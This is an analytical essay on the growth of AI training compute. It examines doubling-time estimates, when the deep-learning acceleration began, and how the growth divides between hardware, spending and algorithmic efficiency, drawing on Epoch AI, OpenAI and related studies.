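Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database has no entry explaining the lower AlphaGo Zero figure. Early growth still looks fast with the lower figure, because Google's translation system implies almost the same growth rate as OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. But the estimate for the translation system includes the guess about its training data, which could be off by a factor of three either way. The very largest runs probably doubled about every four months until about 2016, but the evidence for a doubling time of 3.4 months in particular is weak.

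The same outlier also affected measured growth in the years that followed. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. He concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

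Lyzhov was right that nobody had trained such a model, and his warning against extrapolating the 3.4-month line has held up well. The stall is less certain because it depends on the estimates of the time, in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's current figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much. The largest run in the list by May 2018 is then ResNeXt-101, and compute grew 36-fold in the two years from that run to GPT-3, doubling every 4.8 months. Whether there was a stall may depend on whether the compute AlphaGo Zero used to play games against itself counts as training.

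Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also judged that OpenAI's rate of growth could not last long. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more compute than the model that popularised deep learning in 2012. If those two models are GPT-3 and AlexNet, compute doubled 19.2 times in 92 months, or once every 4.8 months. By 2020 the largest runs had already fallen well behind a 3.4-month doubling trend.

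### Was it 2010 or 2012?

Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes either slope (the doubling time after the break is 5.6 or 5.7 months), so the slopes can't be used to date it. The gap between the two fitted lines at the break is more informative. With a 2010 break, the slow line ends at 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the fast line starts at 10^15, about 5 times higher. With a 2012 break, the slow line ends at 3 × 10^15 and the fast line starts at 10^17, about 33 times higher. Leaving out the exceptionally large models reduces these gaps to factors of about 2 and 13.

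A 33-fold gap can open between two separately fitted lines even if the data contain no noticeable jump, as Sevilla and colleagues found. Suppose growth sped up around 2010 and an analyst splits the data at 2012. The slow period then includes seven models from 2010 and 2011 that already sit above the trend of the 19 older models. These seven pull the end of the slow line upwards, but they are too few to raise it far enough to meet the fast line.

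The published fits are consistent with this. Moving the split from 2010 to 2012 adds seven models to the slow period and raises the compute at the end of its fitted line 15-fold. Two or three years of growth at the old rate would have raised it only two- or threefold.

Another way to date the break is to extend each pair of lines backwards until they cross. At the 2010 split, the gap between the lines is 0.70 orders of magnitude. The fast line rises by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and the slow one by 0.17, so the gap shrinks by 0.48 with each year back, and the lines meet about a year and a half earlier, in mid-2008. At the 2012 split, the gap is 1.52 orders of magnitude and shrinks by 0.45 with each year back, so the lines meet 3.4 years earlier, again in mid-2008. The agreement is partly luck, because Sevilla and colleagues round the heights to one digit and the crossing could easily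 be a year off. Still, both splits put the break before 2010 if compute never jumped.

The early trend line is fitted to so few models that its end could be several times too low, so the fact that the two lines cross in 2008 is not evidence that the growth rate changed that year. If the early line ended five times higher, the lines would meet in 2010. The heights of the lines are, however, evidence against a change as late as 2012.

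Individual models support this. Epoch AI lists ten notable models with compute estimates from 2010 and 2011. All ten lie above the extension of the slow line, which would be very unlikely if models were still scattered evenly around the old trend. The excess ranges from about 1.5 times, for the Montreal digit recogniser of May 2010, to about 200 times, for the Johns Hopkins language model four months later. However, the ten are not independent, since four come from one Swiss laboratory, and, as before, the comparison is weaker if the slow line ends too low.

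Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as their default mainly for historical reasons. Many accounts start the deep learning era with AlexNet, because it was large, ran on graphics chips and beat older methods by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues point to earlier systems with the same features:

- Researchers had trained a network with 100 million weights on graphics chips by 2009, when AlexNet's 60 million were still three years away. Networks with up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output) existed in 2010, against eight in AlexNet by the paper's count.
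- One group had made the case for using graphics chips in machine learning in 2005, and another had trained image networks on them by 2006.
- In 2010, neural networks set records on handwritten digits and on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal. Deep networks later won a traffic-sign competition against traditional methods, also before AlexNet.

In speech recognition, a 2009 workshop that Geoffrey Hinton helped to organise argued that the field needed deep networks. Four leading speech laboratories had come to share that view by early 2012, months before AlexNet won its contest in September.

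This is good evidence that deep learning did not begin with AlexNet. It is weaker evidence about compute, because researchers can take up a method years before they scale it. The two main sources also disagree about how common graphics chips were in machine learning before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues write that training large models on them was already common by 2010, while OpenAI describes any use of them for machine learning as uncommon before 2012, though both could be describing the same few laboratories.

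The compute figures are a better guide to the date than the history, and they favour a bend around 2010 or a little earlier. AlexNet came two or more years into the faster growth. At its release, its compute was about 8 times above the fast-growth line for a 2010 break, which is well within the ordinary scatter. It was about 20 times above the line's value at the start of 2012.

### Testing for a break

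So far the break has been an assumption. Sevilla and colleagues picked a date, fitted a line on each side and compared the slopes. A proper test would ask whether a bent line describes the data better than its competitors, which are usually these:

| Shape | What it assumes | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | One growth rate throughout | 2 |
| Kinked line | The growth rate changes at one date, and compute does not jump | 4 |
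| Line with a jump | The growth rate and the level both change at one date | 5 |
| Smoothly accelerating curve | The growth rate rises all the time | 3 or more |

A shape with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits more closely, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for them. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For fits like these, leaving out a constant that is the same for every shape, it is:

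BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted quantities and ln is the natural logarithm. The shape with the lowest BIC is preferred. Sevilla and colleagues used 117 models in their fits, so ln(n) is 4.76 and each extra quantity adds 4.76 points to the BIC. A kinked line has two more quantities than a single line, which add 9.5 points, so it has a lower BIC only if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 8 percent. A line with a jump has three more quantities than a single line, so it has to reduce the error by more than about 11.5 percent.

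A kink at 2010 would almost certainly meet that standard, because the two slopes are so far apart. Distinguishing a kink from a smooth curve is harder, and no published test seems to span 2010. In 2024 Epoch AI compared single, kinked, broken and accelerating trends, but only on models released from 2010 onwards. Those tests can detect a second change in the growth rate but not the first, because every model in them comes after it. Epoch AI noted that the contrast before and after 2010 might reflect smoothly accelerating growth, and left the question for future work.

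The tests still help somewhat, because smooth acceleration should have continued after 2010. For example, a curve whose slope, in orders of magnitude a year, rises by about 4.7 percent every year can match the average slope in both periods, 0.17 before 2010 and 0.65 from 2010 to 2022. On that curve, compute grows by a factor of 1.08 a year in 1952, 3.1 in 2010 and 7.0 in 2022, so growth should have sped up a lot during the 2010s.

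Epoch AI's data on 333 notable models neither confirm nor rule out accelerating growth. A single line had the best BIC, followed by the accelerating curve (2.7 points worse), the kinked line (6.2) and the jump (9.5). These margins are small and unstable. In bootstrap samples, the kinked line beat the single line 42 percent of the time, the jump 46 percent and the accelerating curve 24 percent. The evidence against acceleration is much clearer for frontier models, where the accelerating curve scored 37 points worse than a single line because growth slowed.

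Continuous acceleration therefore looks unlikely for the largest models. A change spread over several years, say from 2007 to 2012, would still fit the evidence above, and there are too few models from those years to distinguish it easily from a sharp bend. It is safer to treat 2010 as the middle of a transition than as the date of a sudden change.

One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about a different measure of AI progress, doubted that BIC should decide between fitting one line and two. The commenter thought the choice was mostly a matter of prior beliefs and could think of little better than looking at the chart. This is a fair warning about the smaller changes since 2010, but it goes too far for the 2010 break, where the slopes differ almost fourfold.

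### The frontier slowed around 2018

The clearest later change is in frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. From 2010 to May 2024, their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year on average. A kinked line fits better than a straight one by 21 points of BIC, with growth slowing to a factor of 4.2 a year from about the start of 2018. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

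Those figures leave out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games, and because they made growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. The slowdown appears either way, but including them makes it look sharper, with growth falling to 3.3 times a year.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that experiments before 2018 used little of the computing power already available, so developers could scale them up quickly until runs of about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues suggested several causes for an apparent slowdown between 2016 and 2022 among the large models they studied, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, budget limits, and large models that companies never disclosed. Neither group could say which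 of these mattered most.

Part of the slowdown may come from how the frontier is defined. In 2010 there were few large models, so an ordinary notable model could enter the top ten. By 2018 only a model trained with an exceptional amount of compute could. The sample therefore moves from the middle of the field to its upper edge during the early years, which would exaggerate growth in those years and make the later rate look like a slowdown. Epoch AI found growth between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year with any cut-off from five to twenty, so the choice of ten makes little difference. But under the older definition, based on distance from the average model, the same data gave only 3.7 times a year.

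Growth in training compute did not slow for notable models as a group. Their compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year up to June 2020 and 4.1 a year over the whole period to May 2024. For frontier models, the corresponding factors were 6.9 and 5.3. The choice between the two trends therefore mattered more for an analysis ending in mid-2020 than for one that included the next four years.

### Growth rates up to 2026

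These are the main estimates for recent years, all from Epoch AI:

| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Notable, current regression | 2010 to 2025 | 4.7 times (4.3 to 5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Frontier, top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, top ten | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
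| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Language models, top ten | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |
| Frontier language models, top five | 2020 to November 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI's headline growth rate for notable models is still 4.4 times a year, while its current regression gives 4.7. The older figure falls within the new estimate's interval, and the two rates, compounded over ten years, differ by a factor of only 1.9. The fit has an R² of 0.60, so release date accounts for 60 percent of the variation in log compute. The other 40 percent is the spread between models of the same age, which has not shrunk as the database has grown.

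The growth rate for language models, 9.5 times a year, is the outlier. Language models started out using little compute and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. After that, training compute for the largest language models grew about as fast as for other frontier systems. Extrapolating 9.5 times a year from 2020 would have given more than 850-fold growth by 2023, compared with 125-fold at 5 times a year.

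Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own rates. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4 times a year predicts 1 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, and 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, is 2 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the predictions are 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate is 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI already knew these estimates when it chose the rates, so this is only a check against past data. With only the data available before GPT-3, it would have used a growth rate anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year.

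Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is based on the top five language models, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Compute for the single largest run has grown a little more slowly. It rose 1,600-fold in the just over five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch AI's list, or 4.2-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, Grok 4 would have used about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice its estimated total.

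## What made training compute grow faster

After about 2010, laboratories used more chips for each training run, bought faster chips and ran them for longer. Analysts can treat training compute as a product of several factors to measure how much each change contributed.

### Splitting growth into factors

The formula for estimating a model's compute from its hardware also shows how compute can grow:

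Training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

The same total can also be expressed in money:

Training compute = dollars per run × operations per dollar

Here, "dollars per run" means the share of the hardware's price that a run uses up. A run that occupies a chip for one month of its two-year working life uses up a twenty-fourth of the chip's price. More chips, more expensive chips and longer runs all raise the dollars per run. Better utilisation and chips that are faster for their price raise the operations per dollar.

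When quantities multiply, their logarithms add, so growth rates in orders of magnitude can simply be added up. OpenAI's hardware estimates for AlexNet and for Xception, a later image network from Google, give a simple example:

| Factor | AlexNet | Xception | Multiple | Orders of magnitude | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 60 | 30 | 1.48 | 50% |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 8.5 × 10^12 | 5.4 | 0.73 | 25% |
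| Training time | 5.5 days | 30 days | 5.5 | 0.74 | 25% |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 33% | 33% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Training compute | | | 880 | 2.94 | 100% |

Speed per chip is a poor measure of hardware progress because a laboratory can also get faster chips by paying more for each one. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's recent GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful as its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, and the rest of the gain came from higher spending per chip.

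### Graphics chips as a one-time gain

A graphics chip has many slow, simple cores, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that power consumption tends to rise with the square of a core's clock speed, so 16 cores at a quarter of the speed use about as much power as one fast core and do four times the work. The many cores help only if the work splits into pieces that can run at once, as the matrix multiplications in a neural network do.

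Researchers proposed using graphics chips for machine learning in 2005. A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* showed how to turn the calculations of an image network into matrix multiplications and run them on a graphics chip. The programming was hard. Cireşan and colleagues (2010) recalled in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that, until 2007, the only way to use a graphics chip was to rewrite the problem as graphics operations. NVIDIA's CUDA software then let programmers write general calculations directly.

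Graphics chips trained neural networks many times faster than ordinary processors. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) puts the speed-up at 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) reports speed-ups over optimised processor code ranging from just over 10 times for small networks to more than 60 times for very large ones. One pass through the training data took 35 minutes on the graphics chip and more than 35 hours on the processor. At one thirty-fifth of the speed, AlexNet's training would have taken more than six months instead of five and a half days.

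These figures compare speeds, not costs, and they depend on how well the programmers tuned the slower version. They are still good enough to distinguish a one-time increase in training compute from a change in its growth rate. Switching to graphics chips raises a laboratory's training compute once. After that, its compute returns to growing at whatever rate its chips and budget allow.

The one-time gain from the switch could account for only a few years of the faster growth, which has lasted much longer. Training compute grew by about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and 0.63 a year from 2012 to 2022, a difference of 0.46. A 35-fold gain is 1.54 orders of magnitude, enough for a little over three years of that difference (1.54 / 0.46 = 3.3). A 60-fold gain would be enough for not quite four.

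A one-time gain can still raise a fitted growth rate. Suppose a sample is spread evenly over the ten years from 2012, and a one-time gain makes training compute 35 times higher for every model after the first year. The jump would add about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year to the fitted slope, an eighth of the total. The true effect could be smaller, since several of the best-known networks already ran on graphics chips by 2012, or larger if many laboratories switched later.

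Graphics chips also affected the growth rate of training compute, because without them hardware progress might have fallen below its historical rate. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) describes a dramatic slowdown in the yearly improvement of general-purpose processors, just as machine learning began to need much more computation.

Lower-precision arithmetic brought a second one-time gain. Chips can do more operations a second on numbers with fewer digits, and neural networks tolerate the rounding well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) estimates that these specialised number formats improved price-performance by up to ten times. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) found that much of the previous decade's increase in chip speed came from support for lower precision. Within any one number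 format, speed rose by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

### From a few chips to thousands

OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 partly to better hardware, but mainly to larger numbers of chips working in parallel, which took both new methods and a willingness to spend more. It divided the years up to 2017 into three periods:

| Period | Typical large runs | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
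|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 graphics chips at 1 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 graphics chips at 5 to 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | Much greater parallelism, specialised chips and faster connections | No range given |

In the first period, few laboratories had the software and equipment to train one network on many chips. In the second, laboratories mostly used data parallelism, in which each chip works through different examples and the chips then combine their adjustments to the weights. Adding chips has diminishing returns, because once each adjustment is based on plenty of examples, more examples barely improve it.

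From 2016, researchers found ways around this limit for some tasks. They learned to train with huge batches of examples, and they took on projects that divide into separate jobs, such as testing thousands of network designs or having a Go program play many games against itself. Google also built its own chips for neural networks, called TPUs.

The growth can be roughly broken down by comparing the midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, of the ranges for the first two periods. The number of chips rose about 11-fold and the speed of each chip fivefold, for a combined factor of 56. Training compute rose 100-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for longer runs and better utilisation. On the same scale, more chips account for roughly half of the growth, as they did between AlexNet and Xception. The fivefold rise in speed is too fast to be hardware progress alone, so laboratories were probably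 buying better cards as well as more of them.

Thompson and colleagues give the example of NoisyStudent, an image network from 2019. It trained for six days, about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 TPUs instead of two graphics chips. They considered using more chips a much less attractive source of growth than better hardware, because costs rise about as fast as compute.

### Hardware progress and spending since 2012

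To find out how much of the growth came from spending, subtract the growth in operations per dollar from the growth in compute. In a dataset of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that the speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, with an interval of 2.24 to 2.72. That is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, or 0.63 orders of magnitude a year:

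0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51 orders of magnitude a year

Spending per run therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year and accounted for about 80 percent of the growth in compute. Over ten years, compute grew about 2.2 million-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of 17 and spending a factor of 130,000. Spending includes the effect of longer runs, since a run that takes twice as long uses up twice as much of the hardware's life.

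The result doesn't depend much on which chips are counted. For the 26 graphics chips in the dataset that machine learning researchers commonly used, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, which lowers the share of compute growth due to spending to 77 percent. Epoch AI suspects that this faster rate partly reflects researchers choosing better chips over time.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of 124 models individually and found nearly the same figure, with costs growing by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022 (interval 0.45 to 0.57). This is only a partial check, because that estimate priced every model using the same hardware trend. A second estimate covered 48 models trained on known NVIDIA chips, used the prices of those chips, and gave 0.44 orders of magnitude a year.

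So far this explains the growth after 2012, which is not quite the same as explaining why growth became faster. For that, the years before 2010 need the same treatment:

| Growth in orders of magnitude a year | 1952 to 2009 | 2012 to 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.17 | 0.63 | +0.46 |
| Operations per dollar | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.15 | −0.07 to +0.02 |
| Dollars per run (the remainder) | −0.02 to +0.04 | 0.49 to 0.51 | +0.45 to +0.53 |

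The early range for operations per dollar comes from Epoch AI's collection of older studies of ordinary processors. Those figures imply that the yearly change in the cost of a training run before 2010 was between a 4 percent fall and a 10 percent rise. Thompson and colleagues also concluded that the cost of running such models stayed largely stable over those decades.

Hardware price-performance improved at about the same pace in both periods, so it accounts for almost none of the acceleration, though it contributes a fifth of the growth after 2012. Nearly all of the acceleration came from the rest of the growth, which is mostly spending. Some of the rest will be the one-time gain from switching to graphics chips, which a price-performance trend measured only among graphics chips leaves out. If the switch added 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, as in the example above, spending would still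 have grown by about 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.7-fold.

### The split since 2018

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI measured the growth of each hardware factor directly:

| Factor | Growth a year (10th to 90th percentile) | Orders of magnitude a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50 to 1.91) | 0.23 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times (1.37 to 1.71) | 0.18 | 33% |
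| Speed per chip | 1.41 times (1.36 to 1.48) | 0.15 | 27% |

The product of the three rates is growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the measured 4.2. The gap arises because developers disclose different details for different models, so each rate comes from a different sample. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small.

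The contribution of longer training is surprising, because training time hardly mattered between AlexNet and NoisyStudent, but data on computing clusters support it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of leading private AI supercomputers grew 2.69-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, as the number of chips grew 1.82-fold a year and the speed per chip 1.50-fold. If frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over about the same time, the remaining factor of 1.56 has to come from longer runs, better utilisation or using more of each cluster. This is very close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.53 for the yearly growth in training time.

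Other data suggest a smaller role for longer runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites growth in training time of 1.2 times a year. The higher rate of 1.53 times a year can't last in any case, because in six years it would turn a two-week run into a six-month one.

Cottier and Rahman's team estimated the cost of 41 frontier models and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. By their estimate, GPT-4 used up $40 million of hardware and electricity, though the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. Epoch AI had estimated in 2023 that the cost of large models grew only about 1.6-fold a year. That estimate had a wide interval, and the unusually expensive AlphaGo systems near the start of the period made later growth look slow.

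If compute grew 4.2-fold a year and its cost grew 2.4-fold, a dollar bought 1.75 times as many operations each year as the year before. That is well above the 1.38-fold yearly gain that Cottier and colleagues assume for ordinary hardware progress. Their rate applies to 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the one-time gains from lower precision. Over eight years, the gap compounds to between six- and sevenfold, which is within the tenfold gain that lower precision could bring. The periods don't match exactly, so differences between the samples may explain some of the gap.

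Epoch AI's November 2026 figures are more consistent with each other. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. On these figures, hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth and spending for the rest. The 1.49 estimate has an interval of 1.36 to 1.66 and covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The longer comparison between the P100 and the GB300 also gives growth of about 1.49-fold a year.

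Company budgets have risen at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals also cover experiments and serving customers, so they show that the money was available but not how much went into any single training run.

### Were researchers catching up?

Spending can grow quickly for years if it starts from almost nothing. Epoch AI suggests that growth may have slowed in 2018 because experiments had until then been small for the computing power available (a "compute overhang"). This would also help explain the fast growth before 2018, since researchers who saw that larger networks worked better could scale up without waiting for better chips or much bigger budgets. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but says it is not confident in it.

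The cost estimates give the idea some support. The trend line in Epoch AI's 2023 analysis rises from about two cents per training run in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. Using a $1,000 computer for one month of a two-year life costs about $42, or 2,000 times as much as the typical run of 2009. This ratio overstates the slack, because the two-cent figure is based on graphics-chip prices and most laboratories still used ordinary processors. If those processors did 35 times less work per dollar, the typical run cost 70 cents, and the month of computer use cost 60 times as much.

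Growth of 0.51 orders of magnitude a year closes a 60-fold gap in three and a half years and a 2,000-fold gap in six and a half. So a laboratory could have kept up with the trend until somewhere between 2013 and 2016 by devoting more of a single computer's time to one run. Larger laboratories could have kept up for longer.

But being able to afford more compute didn't mean researchers could use it. Thompson and colleagues quote a 2009 complaint that deep networks were "too slow for large-scale applications", which forced researchers to use smaller models or less data. Until they could divide a training run among several chips, a second computer would only have let them run a second experiment, without speeding up the first.

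Google's experience in 2012 shows how hard this was. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, only about 1.3 times what AlexNet used on two graphics cards. That implies 1.4 × 10^8 operations per second per core. If each core had a peak of 10^10, utilisation was about 1.4 percent, far below the 17 percent that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors. Either the compute estimate is much too low or the cluster wasted most of its capacity. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, written about a year later, treats large clusters and graphics chips as two separate ways to scale up training, each with its own engineering problems.

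Researchers may also have had little reason to train larger models. *Dive into Deep Learning* attributes the popularity of simpler methods in the 1990s and early 2000s largely to the amount of computation neural networks required. Datasets were also small, and the yearly ImageNet competition only began in 2010. If more compute would have brought little improvement on the tasks of 2005, low spending was sensible and there was no backlog of worthwhile experiments.

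Purchase records and usage logs from laboratories before 2010 would help settle this by showing how much computing power they owned and how much of it stood idle. Researchers could then test whether the idle capacity had been worth using by training networks with the methods, data and machines of the period, but for much longer than was usual at the time. Large gains would support the catching-up explanation, while small ones would suggest that better methods or more data had to come first.

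The timing of later growth is weaker evidence. Catching up should produce a burst followed by a slowdown, and frontier growth did slow around 2018, but limits on parallelism, chip shortages and the way analysts define the frontier could also explain this. If catching up were the whole explanation, growth should also have fallen back to about the pace of hardware progress once the slack was gone. Instead, frontier compute has kept growing more than fourfold a year, with companies paying several times more for their largest runs each year.

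## Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

An image network from 2022 beats one from 2012 because laboratories bought more compute and because researchers found better ways to use it. Hardly anyone has trained 2012 designs with 2022 levels of compute, so it is hard to say how well they would do. Analysts therefore measure how much compute newer methods need to match an old result, or fit a formula to many published results to estimate how much each cause contributed.

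### Repeating an old result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown calculated the 44-fold reduction in compute by retraining well-known image networks, mostly with example code from the programming library PyTorch, and counting the training operations each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs.

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's performance in 4 epochs instead of 90, about 22 times fewer, and each epoch took half as many operations, so training used about 44 times less compute. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it reduced training compute by only a factor of 4.3.

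A 44-fold saving in compute over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months and a bit, though Hernandez and Brown report one every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The measured saving depends on small choices about training. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 epochs, and the other 28 added only 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the saving would have been 30-fold, or a halving every 17 months. The size of the steps in which each network adjusted its weights also mattered. These steps usually shrink during training, and many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the step size suddenly dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown shrank the steps gradually instead, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four with no meaningful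 effect on final accuracy.

The rate of algorithmic progress also varies by task. In translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go result mostly reflects the work of one group over a short time.

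### Why the target matters

If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with somewhat more compute, so new methods save only a little. If the target is very hard, old methods may need an impractical amount of compute or never reach it, so the saving looks enormous. Hernandez and Brown's example is scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They guess that this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

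*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a formula fitted to published results to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach different accuracy targets falls. Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess is right. AlexNet scores about 63 percent.

| Target accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
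| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time varies by a factor of more than ten, but nearly all of that variation comes from the hardest target. It hardly changes for targets between 60 and 80 percent. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown report a halving time of 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months for a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50.

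### A formula for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted an estimate that didn't depend on one target. They extended the collection of image networks that Thompson and colleagues had assembled (124 models by the paper's count) and fitted a formula to the accuracy, date, compute and dataset size of each. They took at most three models from any paper to limit duplication. They left out networks designed by automated search and later re-implementations of old networks, which better software might have improved.

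With the published coefficients filled in, and leaving out the term for random error, the formula is:

Accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and data in multiples of its 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The year terms stand for algorithmic progress and include any improvement over time that more compute or data doesn't explain.

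For AlexNet, σ(0.889) is 0.709 and σ(1.783) is 0.856, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856 = 0.607, a little below the actual 63 percent. Because the two parts are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's dataset, accuracy could not exceed 85.6 percent however much compute was used. Ten years of better methods raise that ceiling only to 87.8 percent. This probably explains why the halving time falls sharply at a target of 88 percent, which the formula makes nearly impossible to reach.

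The halving time is the time it takes better methods to add as much to C as a doubling of compute would. A doubling adds 0.154 × ln(2) = 0.107, and each year adds 0.159:

0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months because they average over many refits to resampled data. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. In yearly terms, the saving could be anything from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. (The paper also expresses the central estimate as growth of 101 percent a year. This is a continuously compounded rate, so it means that effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year, not twofold.)

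The interval is wide partly because the sample is small and most of its models are recent. The coefficient on the year could lie between 0.028 and 0.212. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to add a mild assumption that the coefficients are close to zero, because without it about 5 percent of the refits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The formula assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate, and they warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace changed.

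They offer two reasons why their estimated halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and neither is very convincing. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But their own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent, so the easy target can't account for the difference. The other is that retraining old networks with modern software hides improvements in that software, such as faster routines for graphics chips. But faster routines let a chip do more operations per second, and both studies count operations. The simplest explanation is noise, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

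### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

A halving time doesn't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms. Because the formula is nonlinear, the same increase in compute improves a weak network more than a strong one. The share of the gain attributed to compute therefore depends on whether an analyst adds the extra compute before or after the better algorithms.

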